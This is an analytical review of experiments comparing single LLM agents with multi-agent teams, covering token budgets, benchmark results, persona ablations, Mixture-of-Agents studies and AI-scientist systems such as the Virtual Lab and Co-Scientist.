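Tran and Kiela used two sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. (An invented example is "Who was mayor of the city where the author of this novel was born?") One set came from the benchmark FRAMES and the other from MuSiQue, limited to questions that need four steps. The prompts they published contain no documents, so the models apparently answered from memory.

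They limited thinking tokens, the text units a model spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The limit applied to the whole system and ranged from 100 to 10,000. A single agent could use all of it in one call, while the members of a team had to share it. The teams had five designs:

- In the *sequential* team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and an aggregator writes the answer. Each worker sees the question, the plan and the earlier results.
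- In the *subtask* team, a planner picks out parts that workers can solve independently and at the same time.
- In the *roles* team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- In the *debate* team, two agents answer and criticize each other's answers, and a judge chooses between the results.
- In the *ensemble*, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

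The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across both question sets and four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro). The second row is for a single agent prompted to consider at least two interpretations of the question before answering.

| Limit on thinking tokens | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
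| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Single agent, longer thinking | 33.7 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Subtask | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

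At 100 tokens, the single agent does worse than every team except the ensemble. At 1,000 tokens, it scores 3.0 points higher than the best team, debate. At 10,000 tokens, it scores nearly the same as the roles, debate and ensemble teams.

The single agent's lead over the sequential team at 1,000 tokens is solid. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 correctly only as a sequential team. For Qwen3, the counts were 96 and 60. With either model, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. These paired counts are more trustworthy than the paper's confidence intervals, some of which don't contain the scores they were reported for. Tran and Kiela also reworded the questions in case the models had memorized them, and the single agent still led by 2.5 to 6.0 points.

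The agents' recorded reasoning gives only limited support to the idea that handing over work loses information. On the 124 questions that Gemini Flash got right only as a single agent, the team's reasoning contained the correct answer in just 23 cases. In the others, the team never reached the answer, so it can't have dropped it at the end, though it may still have lost intermediate facts. Tran and Kiela attribute many of these failures to the team exploring too widely and drifting away from the question. Its reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent's. This breadth also had benefits. On the 72 questions that only the team got right, its reasoning contained the correct answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the single agent's.

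Results differed between models. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent's remaining average lead comes entirely from DeepSeek on MuSiQue, where it beat the best team by 5.7 points. Over the other seven combinations of model and question set, the roles team and the ensemble were ahead by half a point. With Gemini Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every token limit. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the ordinary single agent 41.9%. The longer-thinking prompt, which adds only a few lines of instructions, raised the single agent's score to 45.5%, closing much of the gap.

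### Equal limits and unequal use

Two systems with the same token limit can use very different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens on FRAMES, Qwen3 used an average of 1,307 as a single agent and scored 26.3%. As a roles team it used 4,850 and scored 27.1%, and as an ensemble it used 5,571 and scored 26.3%. The ensemble therefore needed more than four times as many tokens as the single agent to reach the same score. With a limit of 1,000, the ensemble used all its tokens and scored 21.0%, while the single agent used 800 and scored 25.2%.

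These figures show that the single agent uses tokens economically but stops generating long before it reaches the budget. A stricter comparison would use the remaining tokens to draw more samples from the single agent and take a vote. Without that, the experiment can't show what one agent would achieve with as many tokens as the larger teams used.

The results at 100 tokens are also misleading, because both Gemini models reasoned more in debate than alone. Google's documentation describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide that the model can exceed. On FRAMES with a requested budget of 100, Gemini Pro's reported thinking tokens were 84 as a single agent and 317 as a debate team, and its scores were 36.8% and 64.9%. Gemini Flash kept to the limit according to Google's count, but its visible reasoning came to about 200 tokens alone and 850 in debate. Debate's average lead at this limit was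 13.8 points with the two Gemini models and 2.2 points with Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which kept to 100 tokens. Most of the single agent's apparent weakness at small budgets therefore comes from the Gemini models, whose budgets were not equal.

At large budgets, Gemini reports more thinking tokens than its visible reasoning contains. Working alone on MuSiQue with a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, Gemini Flash reported 1,687 thinking tokens, but its visible reasoning averaged 251 words, which Tran and Kiela convert to about 359 tokens. The visible reasoning was almost exactly as long with a budget of 1,000. Google may count reasoning that it hides or shows only in shortened form, but outsiders can't check this. Tran and Kiela therefore compare systems by requested budget, the only quantity they could control.

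The token count also seems to leave out the text that agents write to one another. With a limit of 100 thinking tokens, Qwen3's sequential team recorded 99.5 on FRAMES, but a plan with several written instructions would use up much of that by itself. If plans and messages contain useful reasoning, teams did some reasoning that didn't count toward their limit. This would make the single agent's lead at 1,000 tokens more impressive and the near-tie at 10,000 less favourable to teams.

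The sequential team didn't gain an advantage when the limit was removed either. Tran and Kiela tested five versions of Gemini on MuSiQue with unlimited thinking. With four of them, including the newest, Gemini 3 Pro, the single agent and the sequential team finished within 0.3 points of each other. With the fifth, Gemini 2 Flash, the single agent led by 3.9 points.

### Damaged reasoning

A team might outperform a single agent that uses its own context poorly. To create this situation, Tran and Kiela had Qwen3 write out its reasoning on MuSiQue questions, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. They then damaged the reasoning, left the question intact, and had the model answer from the damaged text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens.

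| Share of reasoning replaced | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The team also did slightly better when a meaningless mask symbol replaced 70% of the words (23.1% to 22.0%), though a gap that small could be due to chance. When Tran and Kiela deleted words instead, the single agent was ahead at 30% and 70% deletion, and the two were about level in between. The single agent stayed ahead throughout when they inserted as many as 30 irrelevant sentences.

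The team overtook the single agent because the single agent's score fell while the team's hardly changed. This is probably because the damage affected only the thinking text. After each step, a worker wrote a fresh, readable message for the next worker to start from. Handing over work can thus protect against errors that build up in one long train of thought. But the experiment didn't test a single agent that has to find its way through a large pile of documents, which is the more common reason for dividing up work. The team's best score under heavy damage was still lower than the undamaged single agent's score.

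### Teams that use tools

Questions answered from memory give a team little to divide up. Kim and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks that require tools, and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). Their 260 configurations combine up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five ways of organizing the work. Apart from the single agent, these were:

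- an *independent* team, whose members work separately
- a *centralized* team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results
- a *decentralized* team, whose members all debate with one another
- a *hybrid* team, which has an orchestrator and also lets its workers exchange messages.

In the independent team, a final step joins the members' outputs without comparing them or holding a vote, so the team's poor results are not evidence against majority voting.

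The centralized team's results illustrate how much depends on the task. The scores are percentages, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 31.9 | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | 62.1 | −1.2% |
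| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on a command line | 34.4 | 27.8 | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | −50.3% |

The gain on financial analysis (28.2 percentage points) and the loss on PlanCraft (28.6 percentage points) are about the same size. The other three team designs also gained at least 57% on financial analysis and lost at least 39% on PlanCraft. All four lost 2% to 15% on software repair. The decentralized team did somewhat better than the single agent on web search (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%).

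The agents' records suggest why teams did worse than single agents in PlanCraft but better in financial analysis. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. A single agent working through the same sources in turn didn't study any of them in enough depth.

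The budgets were less equal than the study's description suggests. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and say they also matched total reasoning tokens. But a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. They also report token overheads of 58% for independent teams and 515% for hybrid ones. If teams did worse despite using more turns and tokens, that is stronger evidence against them. The teams' large gain on financial analysis is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from the additional turns. The natural control would be a single agent made to continue for 28 turns.

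### When a strong single agent leaves little to gain

Across the benchmarks, the single agent's own score was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b,

where b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is positive for weak single agents and negative for strong ones. It reaches zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to solving about 45% of the tasks. Above this threshold, more agents are unlikely to help.

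On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). Kim and colleagues, with good reason, call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The 95% confidence interval for the figure 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the position of the threshold is quite uncertain. On Terminal-Bench, the average single agent scored well below 45%, but using a centralized team still lowered the score by a fifth.

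Chance can also produce part of the pattern. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks each per configuration, so their scores typically have a margin of error of about 20 points. Almost any team will seem to improve on a single agent that had an unlucky run, and to do worse than one that had a lucky run. Low baselines would then go with gains, and high baselines with losses, even if adding agents changed nothing. The effect is weaker on the other four benchmarks, which had 50 to 100 tasks.

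However, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a plausible theoretical reason for real saturation. It models teams as hierarchies whose performance approaches a fixed ceiling as they grow, and it attributes the diminishing returns in Kim and colleagues' data to that ceiling. The paper adds only a small simulation, so it offers an explanation of those data rather than a separate test.

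The full statistical model picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 20% for random choice. These configurations came from the same six benchmarks, though, and the model did poorly at predicting scores on a benchmark it had not been fitted to. It accounted for 37.3% of the variation in held-out scores, while a much simpler model that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36.0%. The detailed measurements of coordination, such as how many messages agents sent and how much work they duplicated, therefore added little to the predictions. An earlier version of the full model, which used four benchmarks and which Kim and colleagues summarized in January 2026, had accounted for 51.3%.

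Mixing different models could in principle help a team escape the limits of the data processing argument, but 13 mixed teams tested on BrowseComp-Plus showed little sign of this. Centralized mixed teams averaged 12.6 points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Decentralized mixed teams averaged 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

### How errors spread in a team

The study's most quoted figures are for "error amplification", which Kim and colleagues estimated from the execution records as 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, with a single agent at 1. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, not how often teams fail. In the reported averages, independent teams solved 37.0% of tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often (63.0% against 53.4%). The 17.2 figure is puzzling even as an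 estimate of extra work, because the same study recorded no coordination failures in independent teams.

Single agents left out a necessary piece of earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Centralized teams, where an orchestrator combines the results, did so in 8.3%, and independent teams in 24.1%. More communication also caused errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

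Error amplification on its own didn't predict performance in the statistical analysis. It did more harm where single agents were already strong, and this relationship held up (p = 0.030) when Kim and colleagues accounted for the dependence between results from the same benchmark.

### Six team systems on ten benchmarks

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared published team systems with a single agent in a common framework called BenchAgent. All of them used GPT-4.1 and were run three times on the same 3,302 problems in mathematics, reading, reasoning, programming and following instructions. The table shows the average share of correct answers and the average number of tokens per problem, including input tokens.

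| System | Correct (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7 | 30,037 |
| Single agent | 76.7 | 23,713 |
| ChatEval | 74.9 | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7 | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.3 | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.6 | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.9 | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent, which tries out and modifies its agents' prompts, beat the single agent, and it did so in all three runs. ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and still did worse. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, so their lower scores don't show how they would do on an equal budget. Fu and colleagues limited the number of steps in each execution of the basic agent, but a team could start that agent several times. They reported token use as a result and did not try to equalize it.

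EvoAgent's advantage doesn't seem to come simply from using more tokens. Nearly two thirds of it comes from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where EvoAgent scored 94.6% and the single agent 78.3%, even though EvoAgent used a third fewer tokens. It also used fewer tokens on the two benchmarks with its next-largest gains, which both test reading and combining facts. On competition mathematics, it used three times as many tokens as the single agent and scored 4.9 points lower. The gains might come from better prompts rather than having several agents. Testing a single agent with a prompt improved in the same way would help separate these explanations.

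Other teams had strengths that don't show in the overall score. LLM-Debate solved 94.7% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 85.0% for the single agent, but it used two and a half times as many tokens. On the benchmark IFEval, ChatEval followed detailed instructions correctly in 85.3% of cases, compared with 63.1% for the single agent, but it used almost 14 times as many tokens. On the thirty problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, ChatEval got 4.4% right, while the single agent got 48.9%. ChatEval also lost correct answers during discussion, as debating teams had done in other experiments. On 371 school mathematics problems where the first agent's answer was readable, the team turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 6.

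The ranking changed again on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that involve searching, reading files and using tools. Jarvis solved 46.7% of the tasks with fewer tokens than the single agent, which solved 37.6%. EvoAgent solved only 36.4% and used more than three times as many tokens as the single agent. With the model Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six teams, including Jarvis by 4.8 points. Each result comes from one run, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

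Even the "single" agent in BenchAgent could pass web searches to a helper. The quality of an agent's software also matters as much as the number of agents. In a separate trial, Fu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which creates agents as needed. It solved 66.7% of the GAIA tasks, 29 points more than BenchAgent's single agent, with about a ninth of the tokens. The two programs differ in too many ways to credit this to teamwork. But the gap is far larger than any difference between BenchAgent's single agent and its teams on GAIA, so a weak single agent could easily make a team look useful.

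### Text that agents read again and again

Token totals like those in BenchAgent include both the text a model reads and the text it writes. An agent usually rereads its whole history before every step, so the total grows quickly even if the agent writes little. Many providers use prompt caching, which stores text they have already processed, and charge much less for that text when the next request begins with it.

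In an invented example, a single agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and takes ten steps, writing 1,000 tokens in each. It reads 2,000 tokens before the first step, 3,000 before the second and 11,000 before the last, for a total of 65,000. Five agents working separately, each with a prompt of the same length and two steps, also write 10,000 tokens in total but read only 25,000. By a simple count of all tokens, the single agent used more than twice as many (75,000 against 35,000).

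Now suppose that stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, and that the five agents can't share it because each agent's prompt starts with different instructions. The single agent reads 65,000 tokens, of which 54,000 are repeats, so its reading costs as much as 16,400 new tokens. The five agents' reading costs as much as 16,000, so the two systems are almost equally expensive.

Which of these budgets to match depends on the research question, but a comparison that doesn't state its choice can favour either side. BenchAgent's token totals count accumulated histories at full weight, so the ratio between two systems' totals may differ considerably from the ratio between their bills.

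## Experiments that remove personas and roles

A team of specialists usually differs from a single agent in four ways: its prompts give the agents identities, it divides the work, it makes more model calls, and it often has information or tools that the single agent lacks. Any of these differences could explain why a team performs better. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to measure its contribution, can separate their effects if it leaves the other three unchanged.

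### Four changes in one team

Suppose a hospital uses a team of three agents, all running on the same model, to check whether a patient can safely take a new painkiller. The first agent's prompt begins "you are a pharmacologist" and asks it to search a drug database for interactions. The second prompt begins "you are a kidney specialist", includes the patient's blood results, and asks whether the kidneys can cope with the dose. The third prompt begins "you are a senior physician" and asks for a decision based on the other two agents' notes.

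Comparing this team with one bare call to the model changes all four things at once. These ablations take them one at a time:

1. *Identity.* Delete the three "you are" sentences and keep the jobs, sources and number of calls. Any loss comes from the identities.
2. *Information.* Take away the database and the blood results. If the team's advantage disappears, the next step is to give both sources to a single agent.
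3. *Division of work.* Each source belongs to one job here, so the experimenter first gives every agent both sources. One version of the team then keeps the separate jobs, and in the other the first two agents both work on the whole question.
4. *Number of calls.* Put all three jobs and both sources into one prompt, so that the model does everything in a single call.

Removing one component at a time can still mislead when components overlap. For example, an instruction to check the kidneys tells an agent much of what the persona "you are a kidney specialist" does. Deleting either one alone might not hurt performance, even if deleting both would hurt it a lot.

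### Persona prompts on questions with known answers

The first ablation is the easiest to run, and researchers have run it many times on single agents. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The personas included 112 occupations as well as relationships such as mother or friend, and the control was the question with no persona.

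Most personas made no significant difference compared with the control, some reduced performance, and none significantly improved it. Personas from the question's field did slightly better than others. Prompts that described the audience ("you are talking to a lawyer") also did slightly better than prompts that assigned the identity ("you are a lawyer"), which does not fit well with the idea that the identity draws out expertise.

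Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rises a lot if the best persona for each question is picked once the correct answers are known. But this allows 162 attempts at each question, and with that many attempts, an agent guessing at random among four options would also be right at least once on practically every question. When they trained programs to pick the persona in advance, the programs often did no better than picking one at random.

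More recent work found larger effects in both directions. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six models with twelve personas, each in short, medium and long versions. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that the persona shifts the model from recalling facts towards following instructions, but this is a guess.

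On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers out of 10, long expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including gains of 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology. Scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. In an example from the paper, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36 and scored 9. With a mathematician's persona, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5. Because MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, that one change would lower the average of ten answers by 0.75.

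The clearest benefit was in safety, where a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%. Personas thus seem to affect the format and tone of answers, and whether models refuse, more reliably than they affect correctness. A team of personas may therefore score higher than a single agent when judges grade reports, but not on questions with an answer key.

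Two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently. Every persona improved the models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona matched to the task did no better than a random one. Hu, Rostami and Thomason attribute the gain to the additional text in the prompt. A control prompt of the same length that assigns no identity would test that explanation directly, and would be useful in any persona experiment.

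These tests cover older or smaller models than today's strongest, and they score one answer at a time. In a team, personas might help in another way, by making the agents' mistakes less alike so that a vote or a critic can catch more of them. Rewording the question or simply drawing another sample also produces variety, so the fair control is the same number of samples without personas. (Riedl's number-guessing experiment tests whether personas change how agents coordinate, which is a separate matter.)

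### A better prompt in place of a discussion

A weak prompt for the single agent can make a team look better than it is, just as a small budget can. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared discussion groups with a single agent on a wide range of reasoning tasks. With a strong prompt, the single agent did almost as well as the best discussion method. The groups did better only when the prompt contained no demonstration (a worked example of a similar problem).

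The other agents' answers may serve as rough demonstrations, so a group helps less when the prompt already includes a good one. In any case, a researcher who spends weeks on the team's prompts and minutes on the single agent's is partly measuring elicitation, the effort put into bringing out what a model can do. These experiments used models from 2023 or early 2024. Newer models reason at length without a demonstration, so including one may no longer change the group's advantage in the same way.

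### Samples from one strong model

Unlike a set of personas, a Mixture of Agents can combine models with different knowledge. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how much those differences contribute by replacing the different models with repeated samples from the best one, a method they call Self-MoA. Both versions use the same prompt for the combining model and normally start from six answers, so they make the same number of calls.

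Wang and colleagues' original experiment favoured different models over repeated samples from a single model on AlpacaEval 2.0. Li and colleagues got the opposite result on the same benchmark. They suspect that Wang and colleagues sampled from a weaker model, which they didn't name. Li and colleagues also tested 13 mixtures of three small models, one general, one for coding and one for mathematics. The table shows scores in percent. For the last three benchmarks, it gives the best of the 13 mixtures, with the general model combining the outputs.

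| Benchmark | Best model, one answer | Different models | Samples from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 53.1 | 59.1 | 65.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

The difference is large on AlpacaEval and negligible on MMLU. On CRUX and MATH, the best mixture scored lower than a single answer from the specialist model, although it used seven calls. On MATH, combining repeated samples from the specialist also scored lower than its single answer, because the general model that combined them was weaker at mathematics than the model that wrote them. When the mathematics model combined its own answers, it scored 69.8%, 0.2 points higher than its single answer.

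Variety did help when quality stayed the same. For about 70 mixtures per benchmark, Li and colleagues fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the system's score, q the average accuracy of the models that proposed answers, and d a measure of how varied their answers were. Both q and d are in standard deviations. On MATH, one standard deviation more quality went with 4.7 more points, and one more of variety with 2.8. For CRUX, the figures were 4.5 and 1.4, and for MMLU 2.6 and 1.8. Adding a different model usually raises d, but if the model is weaker it lowers q, and the second effect tends to be bigger.

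Using Self-MoA requires knowing which model is best, and in these tests Li and colleagues identified it from the benchmark scores themselves. They also considered a pool of questions from MMLU, CRUX and MATH in which the source of each question is unknown. On this pool, samples from the best all-round model averaged 59.7%, and the two best mixtures averaged 59.9% and 60.0%. The difference is effectively a tie, since those two mixtures were the highest scorers out of 13.

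### When different models do help

Two replies argue that Self-MoA wins only under certain conditions. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, point out that both earlier studies blended all the answers into one. Blending can waste an outstanding answer, while a judge who picks a single answer can use it. In their model, M is the average quality of a mixed team's answers, O is the average quality of its best answer to each task, and μ is the quality of the best model alone. A selector of quality s (0 for a random pick, 1 for a perfect one) delivers

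sO + (1 − s)M.

The mixed team beats the best model when s exceeds (μ − M)/(O − M), where s is the share of the gap between a random and a perfect pick that the selector closes, μ is the best model's score, M is the average score of the team's answers, and O is the average score of its best answers. If the best model scores 70, the team's answers average 60 and its best answers average 80, the selector has to close more than half of the gap.

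The experiment compared each system with a single answer from Claude Opus on 42 tasks. A mixed team with a judge had a win rate of 0.81, while three Opus samples with a judge had a win rate of 0.51. The mixed team's win rate was 0.50 with a majority vote and 0.18 with blending.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. When judges who had taken no part in the selection scored the outputs, win rates shrank by 53% to 67%. Blending also failed completely only in this study; blended answers beat the best individual model in both earlier AlpacaEval experiments. Finally, the theoretical model assumes that samples from one language model are too similar for a selector to exploit. That may be true for essays, where the independent judges rated all 756 comparisons among the Opus answers as ties, but it is clearly wrong for mathematics problems, where repeated samples often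 contain both right and wrong answers.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested the other condition, equal quality, using six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. It compared combining three answers from different models with combining three samples from the best model. Using different models was more accurate by 2.7 points on average, and the lead ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of splitting the data. On MATH-500, the lead was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

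Combining different models helped when they were matched for quality because their errors were less correlated. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples from one model. By the formula that Nguyen and colleagues use for shared errors, three answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent answers, compared with 1.2 for three answers from the same model. Without matching for quality, a majority vote over all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models scored on average 10 points lower than the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points lower on easier ones.

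The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Combining different models helps if they are about equally good, or if there is a reliable way to pick the best answer. No comparable evidence supports using different personas in place of different models. A persona team built on one model resembles Self-MoA with a profession added to each prompt.

### The Virtual Lab

The best-known teams of scientific personas have produced laboratory results. Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and colleagues built the Virtual Lab at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub. *Nature* published their study on 29 July 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). An agent with the persona of a principal investigator leads specialists such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert, along with a critic. According to the preprint, *The Virtual Lab*, the agents hold team meetings to discuss an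 agenda and individual meetings to carry out specific tasks. A human researcher gives high-level feedback.

The agents' assignment was to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. They came up with a procedure that starts from four known nanobodies and combines three existing programs:

1. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, evaluates possible mutations.
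2. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how the mutated nanobody and the viral protein fit together.
3. Rosetta refines the predicted structure and helps to estimate how well the two bind.
4. A weighted score ranks the candidates.

This produced 92 nanobodies for laboratory testing. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’* singles out two as especially promising. The commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports that one, a version of the nanobody Nb21 with four mutations, gained binding to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and that the other, a version of Ty1 with four mutations, gained binding to JN.1.

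These results support the claim that the procedure can produce nanobodies with new binding properties, but not the commentary's description of agents that "autonomously generate and validate functional therapeutic molecules". People gave feedback and ran the laboratory tests, and binding is only an early requirement for a treatment.

The laboratory tests also can't show whether the personas or the meetings mattered, because every nanobody came from the same procedure. The Virtual Lab combines all four changes: identities, separate jobs, many calls and powerful specialist software. The software could well explain the results instead, since ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta evaluate the proteins. A test of the team structure would need one agent to design its own procedure with the same software, number of calls and human feedback, and a laboratory to test its nanobodies alongside the team's.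 The preprint's abstract mentions no such comparison. A simpler experiment could delete the professions from the prompts and check whether the agents still choose the same three programs.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist divides its work by function, with little emphasis on professions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor agent that distributes tasks among six kinds of agents, all running on Google's Gemini models. These agents generate, review, rank, and improve hypotheses, group similar ones, and summarize lessons from the process. The ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and adjusts their scores on the Elo scale used in chess.

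Laboratory evidence supports the system's output in three areas:

- For acute myeloid leukaemia, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs and combinations of drugs. Experts selected among the suggestions, and several killed leukaemia cells in laboratory cultures at doses that patients could plausibly receive.
- For liver fibrosis, it suggested new drug targets. Acting on them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.
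- In bacterial genetics, researchers asked about a question that their group had already answered but not yet published. Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism, in which certain pieces of DNA spread between species by using the tails of different viruses.

Experts took part in all three. The first two results are new, and the third is a good check that the system can reach a correct explanation it couldn't have read. Tests in cell cultures and miniature organs are still a long way from tests in patients.

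Gottweis and colleagues ran ablations and regard them as confirming the importance of the multi-agent design, but the examples they highlight support narrower conclusions. Giving the reviewing agent a search tool prevented hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible, which is an effect of the added information. Prompting the ranking agent to stage a debate improved its rankings, which is an effect of the prompt. The improving agent raised the quality of hypotheses by revising them repeatedly, which takes more model calls. None of these findings requires a team, because a single agent could search, debate with itself and revise. The findings also concern the quality of hypotheses, and none of the ablations links a laboratory success to a particular component.

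The comparison with single models leaves the same gap. On 15 research goals set by experts, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher Elo ratings than those of five single models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and its ratings were still rising when the run ended. But the strongest single models were competitive while using far less computation. Experts also preferred Co-Scientist in a blinded rating of 11 problems. Extra computation could explain both results. The natural control would be a single Gemini agent with the same search tool and number of calls.

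### AutoScientists, one component at a time

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) comes much closer to testing what a scientific team needs. Its system improves computer programs by experiment, for example by changing how a program trains a model and measuring the result. Six agents run experiments, and three analysts study the results and propose what to try next. All nine run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They share a record of the best program so far, all results and known dead ends. They criticize one another's proposals, form teams around promising ideas, and reorganize when progress stops.

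The experimenters removed the analysts, then the feedback between agents, and then the freedom to form and reorganize teams. In a fourth version, "independent agents", each agent worked alone and saw neither the shared record nor any comments. The experimenters held the experimental compute constant. The first three tasks in the table come from biomedicine. The last is to train a small language model in five minutes. Its score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

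| Task (measure) | Full team | No analysts | No feedback | Fixed teams | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells (odds ratio) | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
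| Training a language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9817 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

The full team did best on every task, but the most damaging removal differed by task. Removing the analysts hurt most on the heart-channel task, removing feedback hurt most on the blood-protein task, and isolation hurt most on the cell-communication task. On the language-model training task, fixed teams and isolation tied for last. Gao and colleagues conclude that the components solve different problems.

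That conclusion is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the full team vary. On the heart-channel task, three runs scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862, and the table shows the best of them. Their average is 0.853, the same as the independent agents' score. Removing the analysts lowered the score by far more than this variation, so it is the most convincing effect on that task. The cell communication and blood protein tasks have no repeated runs to compare with.

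The ablations also remove more than the components they are named for. In language-model training, the version without feedback also lacked the discussions that trigger reorganization, and the version without analysts had five experimenting agents, one fewer than the full team.

### Did the independent agents have an equal budget?

In language-model training, the six independent agents shared about 50 experiments, the same total as each of the other ablated versions, so each agent could build on only about eight results of its own. Five of the six found the same first improvement within their first two experiments. This version also had no analysts, and Gao and colleagues didn't match the number of tokens in any of their comparisons. The comparison shows that dividing a small number of experiments among agents who can't see one another's results is wasteful, but it doesn't show what one agent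 can do with all the experiments.

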